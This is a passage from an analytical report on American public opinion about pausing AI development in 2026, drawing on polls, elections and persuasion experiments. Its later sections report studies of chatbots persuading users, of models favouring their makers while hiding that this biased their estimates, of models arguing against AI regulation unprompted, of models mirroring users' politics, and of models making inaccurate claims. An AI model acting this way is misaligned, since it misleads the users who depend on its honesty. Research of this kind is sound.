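| AP-NORC | 24–28 Sept 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

### How much of the gap comes from the question

The gap depended more on the question asked than on the date, and the table does not show it growing steadily. In the early summer of 2026, it was 5 points on one question and 22 on another.

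Democrats and Republicans differ widely on questions about the government's record, because answering them means judging Trump's administration, which most Democrats dislike whatever they think of AI. The gap was far smaller when people only had to choose between safety and innovation.

With one question wording, Republicans appeared slightly more cautious than Democrats. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats. A six-point difference in a poll this size could be due to chance, but the poll shows no sign of the usual partisan gap, even though the question mentioned China.

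YouGov and AP-NORC asked almost the same question about the pace of AI, but YouGov found a partisan gap of 5 points and AP-NORC found one of 22, so wording doesn't explain all the variation between polls. The answer options explain little of the difference, since 94% of Republicans in YouGov's poll said either that AI was advancing too quickly or that the pace was about right. Either many Republicans changed their minds over the summer, or the two pollsters reached different kinds of Republicans.

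### Whether Republicans are following Trump

Trump's statements are the most obvious reason Republicans might have changed their minds. He rejected a slowdown on 13 September and the next day called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. If he influenced his supporters' views, the partisan gap should have widened after that.

The timing only loosely fits the idea that Trump's message divided the parties. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* poll, which YouGov conducted on 16–18 September, found that opinions did not closely follow party. YouGov had also found little difference between the parties in May, so its polls show no sudden split. AP-NORC found a wide gap a week later, which may have given Trump's message time to spread. To tell whether the message had an effect, the same pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after 13 September.

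Many Republicans also didn't know Trump's position, so they couldn't follow it. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of them thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. They didn't simply trust him on AI either. While 77% approved of how he was doing his job, only 40% approved of his AI policy. Most of the rest were unsure rather than opposed, so Trump could still persuade them.

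Trump had already taken a side before September, however. In November 2025 he complained that overregulation by the states threatened a "Growth Engine" and that some states wanted to build left-wing ideology into AI, according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). He wanted a single federal standard to replace the rules of 50 states. The large gap in the first Annenberg survey could therefore reflect his earlier statements.

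Polling over a longer period suggests that concern about AI depends partly on who is president. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. People may worry less about a new technology when their own party is in power.

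A leader's position can also push opponents away. *Trump and AI* found that 86% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's AI policy, and some of them may have warmed to a pause because he opposed it. Support for a public stake in AI companies was five points lower when Verasight told people that the plan came from Bernie Sanders, which is slight experimental evidence that names matter. No comparable experiment has tested Trump's name on a pause, so his influence is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the polls can't show how much.

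### Attitudes to government and business

Republicans have traditionally wanted less regulation of business than Democrats, and they might just be applying that principle to AI. The Annenberg figures seem to support this at first. In the summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, but the parties differed far more about what the government should have done.

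But few Republicans seem to dislike regulation on principle, since only 9% said there was too much of it, compared with 8% of Democrats. Another 31% of Republicans thought the amount was about right. They were satisfied with the Trump administration's approach, which doesn't mean they wanted the government out of the market. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles that companies would work out in practice.

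Republicans don't have much faith in the companies either. In a December 2025 survey for Demand Progress, which campaigns against the power of large technology firms, 74% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats thought these firms had too much influence over AI policy. Only 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted them to give safety enough priority, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

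Distrust of government has also shifted from the right to the left. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a January 2026 poll in which 63% of voters had little or no confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Trump's MAGA supporters were the most confident group, whereas traditional small-government conservatives would have been among the least confident. Older views about business therefore look like the weakest of the three explanations for the gap, although they may return if a Democratic president proposes a pause.

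Fear of AI explains a little more of the gap between the parties. In a Politico poll, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but 17% of each group thought it almost certain. The difference is therefore among people who see a serious but uncertain danger. At least 17% of Trump voters (61% minus the 44% who chose a pause) and at least 14% of Harris voters saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't choose a pause.

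### The populist and pro-technology right

Party averages hide disagreements within each party. In Politico's May poll, 42% of Trump voters thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 42% thought the reverse. Spokespeople appeal to these voters with two competing sets of arguments. Their statements show what the arguments are but not how popular they are, because nobody has measured how many people hold each set as a whole.

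Populists on the right see AI as another way for a small elite to gain power over ordinary people. The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, an essay by a conservative who has spent years opposing censorship by technology companies, warns that unaccountable firms will shape what people know and that automation will move faster than workers can adapt. It also raises concerns about privacy and personal freedom. But the writer hesitates over remedies because he thinks sweeping government interventions usually create more problems than they solve. This is a difficulty for populists who like the idea of a pause, since an agency able to stop any laboratory from training a model would itself hold a great deal of power.

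The pro-technology right thinks people exaggerate the danger of AI but not the harm a pause would do. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) compares fear of AI to the Salem witch trials and pandemic lockdowns. It argues that politicians should use good judgement rather than simply obey voters, and that Trump showed leadership by dismissing the panic. The column accepts that chatbots shouldn't help teenagers hurt themselves or criminals rob banks. It suggests that Musk may have called for a slowdown because he wanted rules that would hold back competitors.

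The column's point about motives has some force, since a slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead. It applies less to researchers who resign or critics who never worked in the industry. The column's argument from history is weaker, because the fact that majorities have often been wrong doesn't show that this one is. Whether the fear of AI is baseless depends on what AI systems can do, and the witch trials provide no evidence about that.

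### Supporters of acceleration

Many people who want AI development to continue don't want it to go faster. In the AP-NORC poll, about a quarter of adults were content with the pace and only 8% thought it too slow. Supporters of acceleration argue that delay does harm. If better models would speed up the discovery of a drug, people it could have cured will die during a pause, and nobody will be able to identify them. Some also think that economic growth would make it easier to pay for any harm AI does.

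The medical argument could appeal to either party. In the first Annenberg survey, 57% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, well above the results for the other six areas. Only 25% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats expected a positive effect on the economy. Advocates of acceleration who talk mostly about growth are therefore using an argument that fewer people believe and that appeals mainly to Republicans.

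Supporters of a pause can reply that medical researchers could still use existing models. How much patients would lose from a pause depends on how much better the next models would be at medicine, which is hard to know before anyone builds them.

### Labour and environmental critics on the left

Sanders, an independent senator who usually votes with the Democrats, made the labour case at Georgetown University in November 2025. The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) reports his argument that the struggle over AI is about "who controls it and who benefits from it", rather than whether it is good or bad. He thought AI could widen access to healthcare and education, but that the billionaires investing in it wanted more wealth and power.

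Taken alone, that argument supports redistribution rather than a pause, because a worker who received a fair share of the gains would have no further complaint. A pause could still serve as a bargaining tool by giving unions and legislators time to settle how to divide the gains before companies automate more jobs.

Arguments for a pause that rely on environmental concerns, such as the electricity and water that data centers use, probably persuade more Democrats than Republicans. An AP poll in September 2026 found that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans were that concerned, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That gap is wider than the partisan gap in support for a pause.

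A pause would only partly address the environmental objection to data centers, because companies could keep running and building them for today's models. A company that used clean energy and recycled its water would satisfy many environmental critics even while training the world's most powerful model.

### People worried about losing control

People who fear that AI will escape human control see the danger in more capable systems, so halting their development addresses that fear directly. Clean energy or higher wages would not reassure them. They might accept continued development if researchers could show that a system was safe, which is why many of their proposals would end a pause when a condition is met rather than on a set date.

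Worry about losing control of AI divides the parties less than the other worries do. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, reports in *Americans want to feel in control of AI* that voters who had to choose worried more about AI disrupting the economy than about it slipping out of human control.

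Supporters of a pause could build a majority only by uniting people who want one for different reasons. But a smaller concession than a pause could satisfy several of these groups. If a government taxed AI profits, protected households from higher electricity bills and punished censorship, the only people still supporting a pause might be those who fear a loss of control.

### Why Sanders and Bannon shared a stage

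On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a nationalist and former Trump adviser, spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, which it called the Pro-Human Assembly. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), the programme also included actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

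Sanders and Bannon both criticized technology leaders. Sanders complained that these profit-seeking leaders were making the decisions while the public had almost no say, and Bannon complained that they had money and power but not the public's trust. The institute's 33 principles, which include keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable, are broad enough for a socialist and a nationalist to agree with.

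Sanders and Bannon proposed conflicting remedies. Sanders planned a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who said "we're not doomers", wanted to stop exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Removing those scientists would make a treaty harder to arrange, because the two countries would have to inspect each other's work and trust what they found.

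Such an alliance can block a measure more easily than it can create one. People who disagree about what the rules should be can still vote together against a ban on state rules, as nearly the whole Senate did in 2025. A pause would require them to agree on who must stop, who checks compliance and when the pause ends. These positions can also combine in one person, as in Sanders, who makes the labour argument and also fears that AI will escape human control.

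Politico saw signs of a "tech-skeptical realignment" in its September poll, as quoted by Common Dreams. A realignment would require voters to start choosing parties or candidates because of AI. Neither two politicians appearing on a stage nor a poll about extinction shows that this has begun.

### Voting on data centers in November 2026

Voters got to act on one part of the subject, data centers, on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B.

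Polls had pointed to such a result. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) describes an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. In the Annenberg surveys, Republicans' opposition to a data center in their area rose from 39% to 54% in about four months, while Democrats' rose from 57% to 69%.

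By summer, 54% of Republicans opposed a local data center, 19% supported one and 27% had no preference. If people with no preference split evenly, a town made up entirely of Republicans would have voted against one by about two to one. Opponents could therefore have won these votes without a good year for Democrats. They also had an advantage because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project.

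Voting against a data center doesn't amount to supporting a pause, though someone who dislikes AI might do both. Opponents of data centers cite electricity bills, water and air pollution, all of which a better-designed building could reduce. A company that loses a vote in one county can build in another and keep training its next model in the meantime.

In the Annenberg surveys, people's views of local data centers were largely separate from their views of AI. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between spring and summer, but the share of people who expected AI to harm the country didn't rise. In the summer, 54% of people who never use AI expected it to have a negative effect, compared with 29% of those who use it often, but 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed local data centers.

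Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* similarly calls fear of extinction and anger at data centers "two distinct channels of opposition". Politicians can address one without addressing the other. In September, the House of Representatives scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield households from higher energy costs caused by data centers. The bill could satisfy many voters who oppose data centers without slowing AI.

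The votes could still slow AI, whatever the voters intended, if enough places refused data centers and companies ran short of computing power or had to pay more for it. That slowdown would not come with safety tests or apply to other countries, and it would end as soon as companies found somewhere else to build.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on the same day, but this is weak evidence about support for a pause, because neither party had been willing to make distrust of AI companies a main campaign theme, according to *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026). AI did come up in individual races. Townhall's column predicted that anger about data centers would hurt a Republican senator in Ohio and a Democratic challenger in New York, so the issue didn't favour one party everywhere. Campaign money may also have made candidates cautious.

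Voters had little reason to see the election as a choice between a party that would pause AI and one that wouldn't. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their party was better at handling AI, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Most voters also considered other issues more important than AI. A pollster interviewed 3,008 registered voters around the start of June for Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. While 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% listed it among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, didn't list AI.

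The title's "don't care" is a harsh reading. Some of these voters may have doubted that any candidate could prevent the disaster, or pictured it happening long after the next election. Others may be struggling to pay their rent and put prices first even if AI frightens them. All of these voters might vote for a pause if a candidate offered a believable one. Those who gave the pollster an opinion they didn't really hold, as some may have, probably wouldn't.

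The warnings of September don't seem to have moved AI much higher among voters' priorities. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. The poll's sponsor had reason to hope AI would rank higher, since it was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had opposed. Days before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Both results can be true because voters can oppose superintelligent AI without basing their vote on it.

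A small group of voters who care about AI can decide a close race. Suppose 6% of voters chose their candidate because of AI, and 60% of them preferred the one who promised stricter limits. That candidate would gain 1.2 points over the rival (6% × 60% minus 6% × 40%), enough to decide a very tight contest but not to overturn a landslide. If both candidates avoided the subject, even strong views on AI would not affect the result.

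## Whose minds change under arguments against a pause, including arguments made by AI?

Arguments about AI mostly change the minds of people who disagree with them at first. People without a firm view are the most likely to become less willing to act. Conversations with chatbots change opinions more than written messages do, even when the chatbot knows little about the person. The experiments behind these findings covered jobs, regulation and political issues other than a pause, so applying them to a pause is an inference.

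### Three speeches about AI and jobs

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read one of three randomly assigned short speeches by an invented politician, and the rest read none.

In the optimistic speech, the speaker predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised that "the march of technology is not stopped because of misplaced fears", which comes close to an argument against a pause. In the pessimistic speech, the speaker predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the speaker called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers from it.

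Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave reasons, and chose any policies they liked from a list of nine. They could also say they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

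The table shows how many percentage points each speech added or subtracted, compared with no speech.

| Response | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
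| Willing to sign the optimistic petition | No clear effect | −3.4 | No clear effect |

The optimistic speech barely changed opinion, since over 60% of the people who read it still wanted intervention. It had more effect on willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, which fell by 2.3 percentage points from 17%, a loss of about one willing signatory in seven. The pessimistic speech changed more opinions but didn't clearly increase signatures. If arguments about a pause work the same way, opponents could discourage its supporters from acting without converting many of them, and supporters could change people's minds without getting them to do more.

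These results concern what people said they would do. Only about 3% of the sample later signed on the website, and Battiston and colleagues couldn't trace those signatures to the speeches.

They conclude that politicians have good reason not to campaign on AI, because talking about it makes voters less willing to act. That seems too much to conclude from a three-point drop in an online survey. The finding also reflects late 2024, when party leaders hardly mentioned AI. By September 2026 the president was arguing about it in public, and voters had heard real speeches from politicians they already liked or disliked.

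None of the nine policies was a pause. The closest was stronger regulation of AI and social media, which Battiston and colleagues grouped with breaking up large technology firms. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for this group. Perhaps reading any speech on the subject made people tick more boxes.

### Prior beliefs and personal circumstances

Before the speeches, people described in their own words what automation and AI were doing to jobs. Of their answers, 37% were pessimistic, 23% were balanced, 11% were optimistic and 29% expressed no clear view.

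The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. The pessimistic speech made people, mostly optimists, more likely to mention job losses. This is partly unavoidable, because someone who already worries about job losses can't start worrying about them. But the speeches did influence people who disagreed with them, instead of only encouraging those who agreed. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who had expressed no clear view. Hearing a politician's case seems to have put them off the subject.

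Personal circumstances mattered less. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology, country, knowledge of AI or willingness to take risks. The speeches also didn't make people more worried about their own jobs, so they attribute the changes to concern for society as a whole. Experiments that tell workers about the risk to their own occupation test self-interest more directly.

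People over 65 were an exception. The pessimistic speech raised their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points, compared with a negligible rise in the whole sample. Battiston and colleagues tested many groups, and some will differ by chance, but this effect is about four times its standard error. Most people over 65 have retired, so fear for their own pay can't explain it. They may have been thinking of their children or the country.

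None of the effects on policy views lasted. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later and found no remaining difference between those who had read different speeches. An American election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between, and a few paragraphs from an invented politician were unlikely to affect people's views as much as either event.

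### Changing beliefs without changing policy views

An argument can change what someone believes about AI but hardly affect what they want the government to do. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. They told some that AI can save energy, for instance in buildings, told others that AI uses as much energy as some countries, and gave the rest no information.

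People answered on scales from −100 to 100. Bad news lowered their view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5. Good news improved their view of the impact by 21 points and lowered support for regulation by 4, though the change in support narrowly missed statistical significance. In both directions, beliefs moved about five times as far as policy views. If views on a pause respond similarly, an advertising campaign could convince many people that AI is good for the planet, but few of them would stop supporting a pause.

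Bad news also affected views on other subjects, making readers expect AI to be worse for humanity as a whole, while good news had no such effect. This difference may favour supporters of a pause, or it may only reflect the scope of the two texts. The bad news was about AI in general, while the good news was about particular technologies, so people had less reason to generalise from it.

The news had almost the same effect whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. But neither is a party leader, so this doesn't show that elite cues are weak.

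### How far support moves with the alternative on offer

A campaign can also change whether people support a pause without changing their views, by changing the alternative they compare it with. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026, most voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but not to safety standards.

The survey repeated this test with data centers. When the alternative was a local data center with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters preferred to ban it. When the alternative came with safety requirements, protection against extreme risks and help for workers, 38% preferred the ban. Support for the data center ban therefore fell by 19 points, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI.

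Support for federal oversight was steadier, ranging from 59% to 78% across eight questions, partly because the proposals differed as well as the wording. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models and highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The institute favours such standards, so it had an interest in making "no regulation" look extreme.

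In the survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is close to a conditional pause. Since 66% chose standards over the temporary ban, at least 48% must have given both answers. Those answers can be consistent, because a voter can accept models somewhat better than today's and still oppose superhuman ones. Agreeing with a single statement is also easier than choosing between two policies.

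### Arguments that worked on liberals and conservatives

Focus groups can suggest why an argument fails, but they can't measure how many people it would persuade. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious describes two rounds of focus groups it held in July and August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women reacted to scripts about AI as they listened.

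In July, the AI safety script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced their warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific measures, such as a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, but disliked the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Conservatives worried more about China, and some of the men feared that nothing would restrain China if America held back. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which suggests that they objected more to America acting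 alone than to limits.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script on health, food and economic growth, and participants disbelieved many of its claims. This is weak evidence that optimism fails. The document names no client, but its aim is to find a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", and people with that aim have little incentive to write the best case for the other side. Engagious also changed more than one part of the safety script between rounds, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the better reception in August.

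A real incident would help supporters of a pause only while people remember it and believe it could happen again. Opponents could answer that companies had fixed the fault that caused it. Engagious doesn't report testing that reply.

### How far a chatbot can shift an opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far conversations with chatbots shift political opinions. They ran three experiments from December 2024 to May 2025, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues.

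Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations averaged nine minutes and about seven exchanges. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points towards the position it argued for. GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points and xAI's Grok 3 moved them 9.1. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5.

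When support for a pause falls by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the share of people who change sides depends on how many started near the middle, and it need not be 10%. A supporter at 55 would drop to 45 and become an opponent, while one at 90 would drop to 80 and remain a firm supporter. Many supporters may be near the middle, since most Americans who supported a pause in 2023 worried little about AI in their daily lives.

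As with the speeches, people who disagreed changed their views the most. The average shift was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed with the model's side. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifts views by 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. People who disagree have more room to move on the scale, which probably explains some of the gap.

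Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so a ten-point shift would shrink to about four points. This effect was far more durable than that of Battiston's speeches, possibly in part because people spent several minutes hearing facts and responding, instead of reading a politician's promise.

These models are now old, so the results probably understate what current ones can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four later experiments in which AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders. Participants weren't told which they were talking to.

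### Personalising the message adds little

If job, wealth and party strongly affected which arguments work, a chatbot given this information should be much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising the conversation. They gave models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, or used a second model to choose each reply based on all this information. On average, personalising added 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

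This suggests that opponents of a pause would gain little from writing one script for shareholders and another for nurses. But the chatbots without personal details could still respond to whatever people told them. A nurse who supports a pause because she fears for her job will probably mention that fear, and any competent chatbot can then address it. Her job may therefore still matter, even though the experiment shows that knowing about it in advance adds little. The result is also an average over hundreds of issues, and a pause would affect people's finances more unevenly than many of them do.

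Telling models to use plenty of information helped more, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Training one small open model to choose persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Campaigns for or against a pause could therefore build a persuasive model without an AI company's help.

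The extra facts were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The number of claims mattered, but their falsehood doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since ordering a model to invent facts made it no more convincing. A chatbot arguing about a pause can cite many disputed figures, such as AI's share of economic growth, and few people could check twenty of them during a conversation.

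The greatest limit on this kind of persuasion is the difficulty of getting people to take part. The participants were paid to talk about politics. If a chatbot moved everyone who discussed a pause with it by ten points, but only one adult in fifty ever did so, average opinion would move by 0.2 points.

### Whether chatbots lean against regulation on their own

A chatbot might influence far more people if it had a bias of its own, because nobody would need to organise a campaign. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in the UK. Some participants talked aloud about feminism with a version of GPT-4o that had no instructions to take a side, and their views still became more favourable to feminism.

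There is little direct evidence on whether chatbots favour or oppose a pause or AI regulation, but several studies have looked for related biases. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated stories about their own makers more favourably than models from other companies did. The study found no evidence of this in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

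One of Finke and Casper's 25 questions was whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. In an example they chose as extreme, a DeepSeek model was asked this about an accusation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data. The model answered no and warned against regulating out of "competitive panic". xAI's models scored 0.15 on Finke and Casper's scale, where 0 means no bias towards the maker and 1 means complete bias.

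Being loyal to an AI company doesn't necessarily mean opposing a pause. Anthropic has called for a slowdown, so a model that repeated the company's views would argue for one, while repeating Amodei's view that a pause is undesirable.

Bias in AI models can also affect the economic forecasts that people use to judge a pause. In one test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment in an AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and a Google model was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so comparisons between companies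 are unfair.

Models may also favour AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models often ranked AI first when advising on investments, study and careers. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the salary models predicted by about 10%. A student who relied on such advice might overestimate how much she would gain from continued AI development, which would give her a mistaken financial reason to oppose a pause.

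One study did include arguments about AI regulation. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on persuasive arguments about harmless topics, then simulated a user who strongly believed in legal constraints on AI. Before the training, the model gave this user a balanced reply. Afterwards, it replied that such constraints could stifle progress and hurt small companies, although nobody had told it to persuade. Across a group of claims about weakening control over AI, attempts to persuade rose from 25% to 33%. The benchmark didn't test whether the model would argue equally hard against those claims, so this doesn't establish a general bias against regulation. Still, a company that trained a chatbot to sell things could end up with one that also argues about politics.

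Chatbots may instead tell people what they want to hear. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which simulated users revealed their politics before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's model mirrored every user's views, Google's Gemma refused to take a position, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. None of the topics was AI, but if chatbots also mirrored users' views on a pause, they could make both supporters and opponents more certain. Timoneda also found that Grok's behaviour changed between versions, so any measurement of a chatbot's position on a pause could soon be out of date.

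### Discussing AI safety with AI agents

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied a more closely related question in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They asked 746 Americans to divide a budget between four priorities within an AI safety topic, such as limits on government surveillance and ownership of personal data. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

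People changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 points out of 100 after joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. When an agent interviewed them and then spoke on their behalf, the average change was 13.9 points. These figures count changes in any direction. No group reconsidered its budget without AI for comparison, and some people would have given a slightly different answer the second time anyway.

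The participants were also choosing between safety measures, so they couldn't choose less safety or a faster pace. The experiment shows that discussion with AI can easily change people's priorities within AI safety, but not whether it can change their support for a pause as easily.

If governments used such agents to consult the public about a pause, the instructions people gave them could affect the outcome, and lobby groups would learn which instructions work sooner than most citizens. In thousands of discussions with simulated people, agents had more influence over the final budget when they wrote longer messages or cooperated less.

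### Campaign money

Both AI investors and supporters of safety rules put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These early figures don't show what each side spent by election day.

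Neither group offered voters a choice about a pause. Public First Action wants safeguards, and its best-known donor opposes a pause. The money matters for a pause mainly because it could determine whether legislators are willing to limit AI at all.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. Advertisements against him attacked his past work for the software company Palantir and its links to immigration enforcement. Polls on AI would miss voters who turned against Bores for that reason.

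It is unclear how many voters the money swayed in 2026. Earlier research suggests that the number was small where voters could rely on party labels. The political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, on about 34,000 Americans. The effects were small and varied little across groups of viewers. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed field experiments and estimated that campaign contact in general elections had an average persuasive effect of about zero. They found that persuasion was more likely to work in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where party labels give voters less guidance.

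Money spent in a primary could therefore have more effect than the same amount spent in the November general election. Fear of such spending may also deter legislators from proposing limits on AI, even if the attacks would not unseat them.
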